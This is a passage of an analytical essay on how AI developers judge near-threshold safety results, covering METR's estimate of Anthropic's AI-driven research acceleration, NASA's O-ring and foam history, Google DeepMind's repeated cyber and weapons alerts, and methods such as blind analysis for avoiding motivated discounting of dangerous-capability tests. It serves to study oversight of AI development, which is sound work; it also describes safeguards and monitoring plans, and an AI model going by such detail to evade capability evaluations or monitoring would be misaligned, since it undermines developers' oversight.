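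That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other labs, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR had other evidence, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a subjective estimate and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative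 because Anthropic redacted it.

That day Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Someone who had read only the public risk report might have concluded that progress had sped up sharply since August. Some of that apparent jump arose because the risk report had described a figure of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2".

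### What has to double

People can accept all of METR's estimates and still disagree, because the answer depends on what they compare the pace with.

The policy's baseline includes the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and warned that relatively slow progress before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic gained 12 points a year in METR's baseline period, 15 a year in an earlier, faster period, and 23 a year now. Its current pace is 1.9 times the rate in METR's period but only 1.5 times the rate in the earlier one.

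The result is close enough that using the old baseline could reverse it. If Anthropic's progress in METR's baseline period was more than about 5 percent faster than the 2018–2024 average, then a pace 1.9 times as fast as in that period would be more than double the average (1.9 × 1.053 ≈ 2). The comparison is rough because the 2024 wording referred to progress in effective training compute for the world's most capable model, while METR used benchmark scores, mostly from Anthropic's own models.

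The policy also compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. One reading is that this means the pace today's staff and computers would manage without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, other factors account for 0.18 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would then be 1.18 times as fast as before, and the actual pace is

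1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

times that. On this reading, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace before Anthropic crossed the threshold, assuming that AI's share of the increase stayed the same.

| What the pace is compared with, or what has to double | Estimate | Has it doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | Possibly (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison, with other labs' models included | 1.4 | Probably not |
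| The pace Anthropic would manage today without AI | About 1.6 | Probably not |
| Staff productivity, by the staff's own estimate | About 12 | Yes |

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them. METR treated it as very loose evidence. The figure is close to the tenfold speedup needed to double progress in Cotra's model, but her model contains so many rough assumptions that the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

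On November 6, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In her summary of the policy, the threshold is crossed when progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. It seemed to her from METR's report that both conditions were met.

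Her case is strongest on the second condition, because 80 percent is clearly a substantial part. She relied on METR's finding of "about twice" for the first condition, but that finding used a different baseline from the policy's. Her conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic had no faster period before AI began to help. It is also much easier to defend because the policy says that expected progress counts.

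### Not met on November 9, met on November 10

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In the system card, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic amended its prospectus again and said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence from the earlier text: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold."

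Zinner points out that these statements are compatible. The system card was about one model, while the prospectus was about where the company's research was heading. Suppose progress over the past year was 1.8 times the baseline, and Anthropic expects its next few models to raise that to 2.3. In that case, no released model has doubled the pace, but the company expects a doubling, and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

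Counting expectations makes sense for this threshold because faster research appears in a benchmark trend only after the company has built and tested the resulting models. A company that waited for the trend to reach two would be responding to research it had finished months earlier.

But the threshold's second route concerns the pace of progress across models, so it is strange to ask whether Mythos 5.2 has met it. A reader of the system card would have wanted to know whether Anthropic had met the threshold, and the company answered a day later in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12, although Anthropic had promised in the card to say more about acceleration soon.

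In a review on November 11, Mowshowitz wrote that readers of the system card were "being gaslit" about the research threshold. He pointed out that only days earlier METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. His accusation is fair as a complaint about what the card led readers to believe, but it goes too far if it means that the card was false, since 1.9 is below 2 and the card acknowledged uncertainty.

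It is harder to explain why expectations settled the matter in November but not in August. The policy had allowed projections since 2024, so they were neither a new loophole nor a new burden. By August Anthropic had a central estimate just below two, believed that AI was helping to sustain the faster trend and was planning better models, so it would have needed a specific reason to expect the pace to stay below two. It may have had one, perhaps in its forecasts, but those are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. It may also have learned something decisive from Mythos 5.2 or from newer internal models.

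If nothing decisive had changed, Anthropic reread its threshold in November by giving weight to a word it had previously passed over. That would be the opposite of motivated discounting, because the new reading implies more danger. Anthropic's earlier reading would deserve more criticism.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, which gave Anthropic a reason to disclose. But a claim that AI is doubling the pace of research may make its shares more attractive. Outsiders can't judge the determination on its merits, because Anthropic doesn't specify in the prospectus which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

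### Anthropic's reply and its next steps

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded to METR on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made it harder for outsiders to verify METR's work, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their own research.

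He is right about the uncertainty, and METR's wide range of estimates supports him. But uncertainty this large is a better reason to treat the threshold as possibly met than to say "not yet". Anthropic itself regards a doubling as a potential early warning, and a company loses most of the benefit of an early warning if it waits for certainty before acting.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes the policy's plans for this stage. The company would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its bug-bounty programmes do. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry,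 but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

These consequences are milder than those of the original if-then commitments, which probably made it easier to admit that a model had reached the threshold. So a developer can keep the wording of a threshold unchanged while weakening what happens when a model reaches it.

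OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework when it began to suspect that Astra had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It restricted the model while the question was still open, though it could have finished the new version first and judged Astra by that. Rewriting a framework is much less worrying when the developer has already acted on the old version.

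## Normalization of deviance across repeated near-threshold results

A developer can defend its judgment of each worrying result and still, over a series of models, come to accept much worse results than it would have at the start. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers and managers at NASA had repeatedly found damage that the shuttle's designers had not expected. Each time, they analysed it, decided it was tolerable and flew again.

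### The O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two boosters in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage to them.

The joint first showed trouble in a 1977 test, when it opened under pressure instead of closing. This made the second ring a less reliable backup for the first. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not expect significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

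On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Nobody raised it at the reviews before the next flight. After gas damaged two more O-rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that an O-ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Relying on that 5 percent margin, NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

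In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot got past the first ring in several joints and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". On a flight that April, a first ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas also eroded the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, meaning the shuttle should not fly until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

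In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January NASA staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error. As a result, the constraint did not come up in the review for Challenger, which launched on 28 January.

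The commission's flight records list damage or heating of the O-rings on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. On seven of those, it affected the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. These problems had become much more common, from 2 of the first 9 flights to 12 of the next 15. One likely cause was the higher air pressure NASA had begun using to check the joints for leaks, which blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings.

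The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the forecast cold, and their managers overruled them. The people discussing the decision compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no pattern. They would have seen one if they had included the undamaged flights. The segment joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty warmer ones, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

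### Following the rules into disaster

Vaughan studied the case because she expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". The documents changed her mind, and in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) she concludes that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct, and that the managers' supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for instance, was a formal procedure, but the commission's members thought it meant that managers were casually setting requirements aside.

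She gives three reasons why people who followed the rules kept accepting more damage. The team responsible for the boosters had come to believe, with support from tests and calculations, that the joints were an acceptable risk. Budgets and schedules discouraged a long halt for more tests. And senior officials relied on the team's own summaries. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing that named cold as a concern had been cut to one page, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review.

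Vaughan may go too far in saying that nobody broke any rules. The commission found that NASA required the booster project to report launch constraints to a more senior level, and that the project had not done so. She also writes that most launches had no booster problems, which made each problem look like an isolated fault. That fits the first nine flights much better than the later ones. Her later essay, *System Effects*, adds that damage eventually became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

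The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan objected that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe. Both can be right, since Feynman was describing the risk that NASA took and Vaughan what its staff believed about it. Her version is more worrying for an AI developer, because replacing dishonest managers with honest ones would not solve the problem.

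### The conditions for drift

The O-ring history suggests three conditions under which an organisation is likely to drift:

1. It has a stated standard, such as no damage to the rings.
2. Results depart from the standard without causing visible harm.
3. People judge each new departure against the last one they accepted, instead of against the original standard.

NASA met these conditions again with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the design required the tank to shed no debris, but on the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for that flight if they had known about the debris in advance. NASA kept flying, and in 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which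 broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The board found a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a safety guide for chemical engineers, attributes the belief that foam was harmless to the lack of disaster after earlier strikes.

The Columbia disaster is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter of the accident board's report that compares it with Challenger, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

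A more general criticism is that the theory relies on hindsight. Vaughan acknowledges a version of this problem in her later essay, citing the organisation theorist William Starbuck's point that people looking back from a disaster notice everything associated with it and tend to overlook the mistakes the same organisation avoided. Her other examples of gradual decline, which include Enron and the abuse of prisoners in Iraq, also ended badly. Engineers probably often find an unexpected flaw, study it and rightly conclude that it is harmless, but people rarely write about those cases. Without knowing how many there are, we can't tell how often growing tolerance leads to disaster. The three conditions are therefore a reason to look more closely at a series of decisions, but they don't prove that the decisions were wrong.

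### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's reports are a good place to look for drift because several models in a row crossed an alert threshold (its term for a warning line) without reaching the critical capability level. Other near misses, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and its biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, could also be checked for drift, but they involve fewer repeated results on the same measure.

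The series begins with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released it by early April 2025, at first without a model card. According to the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind judged the model to be below its critical levels for cyberattacks. Most of the other results come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, covers the last model in the table. "Weapons" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

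| Model | Date | Result | Stated reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By April 2025 | Cyber alert reached | The company later said it had "confirmed" that the model was below the critical level | Safeguards and more frequent testing, as reported in August |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Cyber alert reached | Struggled with the harder challenges (4 of 12 solved on the main test) | Safeguards and more frequent testing |
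| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Weapons alert reached; critical level undecided | Helped with some stages of an attack; more study needed | Extra safeguards before release |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber alert reached | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 new ones from start to finish | Safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Weapons alert not reached under a revised framework | Answers lacked novelty and detail | Safeguards kept as a precaution |
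| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Cyber alert reached | ConductAtlas gives only the verdict that the model was below the critical level | Safeguards kept |

The cyber results look the most like drift. In August, Google DeepMind said Deep Think was below the critical level because it struggled with harder challenges "which are representative of real-world scenarios". By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, apparently the same ones, and the company had added 13 harder ones. Solving nearly all of the old challenges should have counted for a lot in November, unless they didn't represent real attacks, in which case the company's reason for clearing Deep Think was weaker than it had seemed.

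The critical level also changed between the two reports. In August, a model would reach it by cutting the cost of major cyberattacks to a tenth or less. In November, a model had to provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said in September that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures. The new wording may describe those threats better, but it no longer gives outsiders a figure to compare with a result.

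Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all set off the cyber alert. Staff who have seen the same warning four times without the predicted result could easily start to treat it as normal, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage.

Deep Think had reached the alert for weapons, but Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework, which the company called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro was no less capable on the published tests, scoring significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on the virology troubleshooting test. In August, the company's experts had estimated that Deep Think gave attackers substantial help with parts of the process, compared with searching the web. In November, its red-teamers, experts who try to draw dangerous help out of a model, found that Gemini 3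 Pro gave minimal help.

### The case that Google DeepMind was learning

Google DeepMind had new evidence by November. It had analysed Deep Think further and concluded that the model was below the critical level. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for people with technical training but did little to help those with less, and sometimes hindered them. The company also had preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices used AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was probably the trial that Hong and colleagues later published. If so, the results gave the company some reason to expect less danger from high test scores.

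Unlike NASA, Google DeepMind also responded to its alerts with safeguards. It put them in place before releasing Deep Think, when it had not yet reached a verdict on weapons, and kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro after the alert had ended. If its judgment was too lenient, those safeguards would have limited the damage. NASA had no comparable protection if a joint failed, because the crew's lives depended on the same rings whose damage it had decided to accept.

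The comparison with NASA is also imperfect because any erosion departed from the shuttle's design, whereas Google DeepMind expected some models to cross its alert threshold and had planned for it, so crossing the threshold was not itself a departure from the standard. The company would depart from the standard if it stopped treating the alert as a reason to act.

The first two conditions for drift therefore hold only loosely, and the evidence for the third is mixed. Google DeepMind still compares models with fixed critical levels, though it has reworded them. But it sometimes also compares a new model with earlier ones. In November it described Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people as showing "no significant uplift versus prior models". That would be reassuring only if the prior models were safe enough, and a long series of insignificant increases could add up to a large one.

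On balance, the cyber series better illustrates replacing a failed reason with a new one than growing indifference to danger. The weapons series is harder to judge because the evidence and the framework changed at the same time. Google DeepMind could have separated the two effects by reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert under the old framework.

### What a safe record can show

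A record of releasing models without a catastrophe is some evidence that a developer's warning lines are too strict, but a simple calculation shows that it is weak evidence about rare events. Developers will be tempted to rely on it as they release more models.

Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

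(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. This is known as the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. After 24 shuttle flights without a disaster, the bound was 3/24, or about 12 percent. NASA's record was consistent with a one-in-eight chance of losing the next crew.

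A clean record can still be informative about risk. Someone who thought a risk per flight of 10 percent and one of 0.1 percent were equally likely should, after 24 safe flights, lower the chance of the higher figure from 50 to 8 percent. If the two possibilities were 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the same flights would lower it only from 50 to 45 percent. The record is good evidence against a large risk but almost useless for distinguishing a small risk from a very small one. To show with 95 percent confidence that a catastrophe has less than a one-in-1,000 chance per trial, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without one.

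Few of the millions of conversations people hold with AI models count as trials, because nearly all of those people have no interest in building a weapon. The relevant trials are serious attempts to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many there have been. If 20 capable groups had tried with a model's help and all had failed, the upper bound on their chance of success would still be about 15 percent. If none had tried, the clean record would provide no evidence about whether the model could help them.

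The trials also have to be alike. Launches at 53°F or warmer were little evidence that a launch at 31°F would be safe, and the safe use of one model is little evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe. If a model with safeguards causes no harm, the safeguards may be the reason, so its record can't show that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

Near misses are often more informative than the absence of disasters. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle, but it had found damaged or overheated O-rings on 14 of them, and increasingly often. An AI developer's test scores can be informative in the same way. Google's Gemini models went from solving 4 hard challenges to solving 11 in about three months, and that rise was a better guide to where the models were heading than the fact that no earlier Gemini model had caused a disaster.

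### Telling drift from learning

An organisation that learns may also come to tolerate results it once found alarming, so growing tolerance alone doesn't show that deviance has been normalised. The organisation's response to a result that contradicts its reason for tolerance is more revealing. Thiokol had calculated that no ring could lose more than 0.090 inches. After one lost 0.171, NASA blamed a leak check that had failed to detect a bad seal, raised the pressure used in the check and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong about one kind of joint, he should at least have suspected it was wrong about the other. An organisation that was learning would have reopened every decision that relied on the same calculation.

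Google DeepMind faced a milder version of this when Gemini 3 Pro solved the challenges that had reassured the company about Deep Think. The company sensibly wrote harder challenges, and it kept its safeguards. Its response would have been more convincing if it had also explained whether its earlier view of what counted as a realistic attack had been wrong.

The choice of baseline matters too. If a developer fully reassesses a model only when its score rises more than five points above the previous version's, five updates of four points each would add twenty points without triggering a reassessment. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version would trigger one at the second update. Google DeepMind did roughly that with Gemini 3 Pro. It ran its full weapons tests on an earlier version, checked that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran limited further tests.

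A developer that is learning should also sometimes become stricter, and it should be able to say in advance how much it will tolerate. When Google DeepMind introduced its 13 new cyber challenges, it could have said how many a model would have to solve, and with how much human help, before the company stopped classifying that model as below the critical level. If a later model had then met that threshold and the company had responded only with a harder set of challenges, outsiders could have been much more confident that the company's standards were drifting.

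## Telling a legitimate correction from motivated discounting

A developer that sets aside a worrying result may have found a flaw in its test or may be making an excuse, and its reason can sound equally sensible either way. Philosophers of science have studied this problem for more than a century, because scientists also have to decide what to give up when a prediction fails.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

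The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist must also assume, among other things, that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. But the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes him.

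The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there and sees none. They could give up the belief, or they could decide that they are on the wrong street, mistaken about what brick looks like, or hallucinating. Quine thought people usually change as few beliefs as they can, starting with those least central to them. This is usually sensible, but it is risky for a developer about to release a model, because it favors blaming the test, which changes very little, over concluding that the model is dangerous, which could disrupt the whole release.

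When the invented model from earlier scores 68 percent on a test with a warning line of 60, the developer's position looks like this:

1. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, the questions did not leak, the grader works and the line is high enough that harmless models stay below it, then the model will score below 60.
2. The model scored 68.
3. Therefore at least one of those assumptions is false.

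The developer can, without contradicting itself, keep the assumption that the model is harmless and drop any of the others. Likewise, a developer that gets a surprisingly low score can keep believing that the model is dangerous and attribute the score to poor elicitation.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Sometimes it is right to blame another assumption. Nineteenth-century astronomers saw that Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Nobody found Vulcan, which does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's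 orbit.

Both repairs were respectable when astronomers proposed them, because each specified where to point a telescope. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and he accepted a repair only if it made the theory easier to refute. Imre Lakatos thought this too strict. Astronomers were right to keep Copernicus' theory, for example, even though it implied that nearby stars should appear to shift during the year and no one detected a shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published it.

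The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos divided a research programme into a "hard core" of claims that scientists refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away old failures. According to *Science as Successful Prediction*, a new theory needs "corroborated excess empirical content over its predecessor".

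For a developer, the hard core might be the belief that its model is safe, and the protective belt would be its beliefs about its tests. The objection that the test is unrealistic predicts nothing, but the claim that the model had seen 25 of the questions makes two predictions. The model should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty, and an older model, trained before the leak, should not do unusually well on those 25. If both predictions fail, the leak does not explain the score, just as the supposed planet Vulcan did not explain Mercury's orbit. Lakatos judged a series of theories together, so a developer's third excuse in a row deserves more suspicion than its first.

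The comparison doesn't hold for the risks of waiting. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades while Mercury's orbit remained unexplained, but nobody was in danger while they waited. A developer may have released the model before it finds out whether its explanation holds up.

### Seven criteria

With that in mind, a correction is more trustworthy the more of these criteria it meets:

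1. There is evidence of the flaw apart from the unwelcome score.
2. The developer also checked its low scores for errors.
3. The developer estimated how much the flaw changed the score.
4. It repaired the test and accepted the new result.
5. It took precautions in the meantime.
6. It disclosed the original result.
7. Someone without a stake in the outcome judged the correction.

A developer can't argue that its test must be broken because a safe model got a high score, since the test is meant to help determine whether the model is safe. A high score can still be a good reason to look for a flaw, just as irregularities in the orbit of Uranus were a good reason to look for another planet. But the evidence for the flaw shouldn't depend on the score. For example, when OpenAI's engineers found a coding task whose grader required a function name that the task never mentioned, anyone could confirm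 the fault without knowing which models had failed.

The developer should look about as hard for errors that lower scores, such as a broken tool or a poor prompt, as for errors that raise them, though the checks need not be identical.

A real flaw can also be too small to matter. If leaked questions account for five of the 68 points, the corrected score is 63 and the warning stands, whereas a nine-point correction would bring the score to 59, just below the line. If nobody can estimate the effect, the developer should say that the test is uninformative about this model, and can then no longer cite it as a reason to think the model is safe.

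Repairing the test helps only if the developer commits in advance to accepting the result. Otherwise it can keep making repairs until the model passes. If each repaired version of the test has an independent 20 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model, the model has a 49 percent chance of being cleared at least once in three versions. Repairs can also take too long to help. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that more powerful models are available by the time its biology studies finish.

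Those delays are one reason to take precautions in the meantime. Precautions belong on the list, even though they have no bearing on whether a correction is right, because other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong. They also make the developer's judgment more reliable, because a company that already has safeguards in place gains less by finding a fault in the test. However, a developer that has taken precautions may then never make a determination.

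Disclosing the original result lets other people disagree with the correction. METR (2026) published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report beside the updated one, each with an appendix on the differences. A developer may have to keep some details of a weapons test private, but the score will rarely help an attacker.

An outside judge has less reason to favour the developer but usually knows less about the test, so the quality of the judgment depends on the judge's access to information. According to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This allowed METR to say more than a reviewer who had seen only the public report could have.

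If a developer can't meet every criterion, evidence of a flaw in the test and an estimate of the flaw's size matter most, because without them the developer has no basis for a correction. A developer could take every precaution and publish everything but still be wrong about its test.

### Deciding before knowing the answer

One way researchers in other fields stop a result from influencing how they analyse it is preregistration, in which they record their plan before they collect the data. For a capability test, the developer would record the warning line, the tools and the number of attempts the model gets. It should also record which faults would justify dropping a question, such as "an exact copy of the question appears in the training data" or "two of three outside experts reject the answer key".

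Developers would have to write the plan early. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model, taken at different points in training, so staff could already have seen most of the result by the week before the final test. The plan has to come before the first snapshot, or the final test has to use new questions.

Preregistration also requires researchers to foresee problems, and AI tests often go wrong in ways nobody expected. Blind analysis, which is common in particle physics, is better suited to unexpected problems because it lets researchers correct errors as they find them, while part of the result stays hidden until they have finished. In a search for a rare particle, physicists may hide the range of measurements in which it would appear, then use simulations and the remaining measurements to settle their rules for selecting data before they look at the hidden range.

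Another method is to hide a number that the final answer depends on. Physicists at Fermilab used this method when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret. The team could look for errors without knowing whether a correction moved the result towards the theoretical prediction or away from it. They learned the rate in early 2021, after settling the analysis.

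A developer could do the same by having a colleague add a secret number to the score. If the number is −11, the staff reviewing the test see 57 instead of 68. They can work out that dropping the leaked questions would lower the score by nine points, but they can't tell whether that would take the model below the line. The colleague reveals the number only after they decide whether to drop the questions.

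The blinding would fail if the staff could read every transcript and count the correct answers. Reviewers could instead judge the questions and the grader without seeing the model's answers, or read transcripts from several models without knowing which model wrote each one. Anthropic could also have blinded its survey on Opus 4.6 by having an interviewer who didn't know anyone's original answer ask all 16 people the same follow-up questions.

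While a score is hidden, nobody can act on any warning it contains, so a developer that uses blind analysis should keep every new model under precautions until it reveals the score. Blinding stops people from choosing corrections because of the results they produce, but it doesn't fix a badly designed test or a lenient threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a developer can respond to test results that it could have rationalized as a pass. In its uplift trial, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Everyone in the trial also made critical errors.

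Anthropic could have called this result acceptable under its own cutoff, but judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the group without the model had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been almost 2.9 times.

The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling out the ability and one above 80 percent as a sign that the model had it. Scores in between required more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27.

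Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards without settling whether it had crossed the capability threshold. Under the company's policy at the time, a model needed those safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further study showed that the model did not need them. Anthropic therefore needed evidence of safety before it could relax the safeguards, and merely casting doubt on its tests would not have been enough.

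Anthropic was less strict with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time without the stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, both in the range that called for more evaluation. Anthropic said correctly that the model was below the 80 percent line, but it would have had to score below 50 percent to rule out the ability. Anthropic also had evidence from outside experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to an earlier model, and from the planning trial, where its uplift was only 1.7 times. But the trial used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the determination. The conclusion may well have been right, but Anthropic accepted a welcome result despite knowing that the trial probably understated the model's ability.

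The question about Opus 4 was hard to settle. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests did not show the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". A large laboratory trial had not resolved the ambiguity, and Anthropic kept the safeguards.

Leaving a determination open can also let a developer avoid the duties that a positive one would bring. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how treating a model as if it had reached the threshold differed from the model having reached it, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. A developer that takes precautions while leaving the determination open should therefore accept all of those duties too, because otherwise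 it has a reason never to make a positive determination.

### A rating that Anthropic raised afterwards

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains a correction that went against the company's interests. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low. The August report raised that February rating to low because Anthropic had discovered that part of its protection had been missing.

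From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

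This mistake concerned safeguards, so Anthropic did not reinterpret any test of what its models could do, but the case meets several of the criteria. The evidence of the flaw was independent of the rating, and Anthropic gave readers both the old and new ratings. It also acknowledged that finding this gap made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered. Morton Thiokol failed to draw the same conclusion when an O-ring eroded by nearly twice its calculated maximum.

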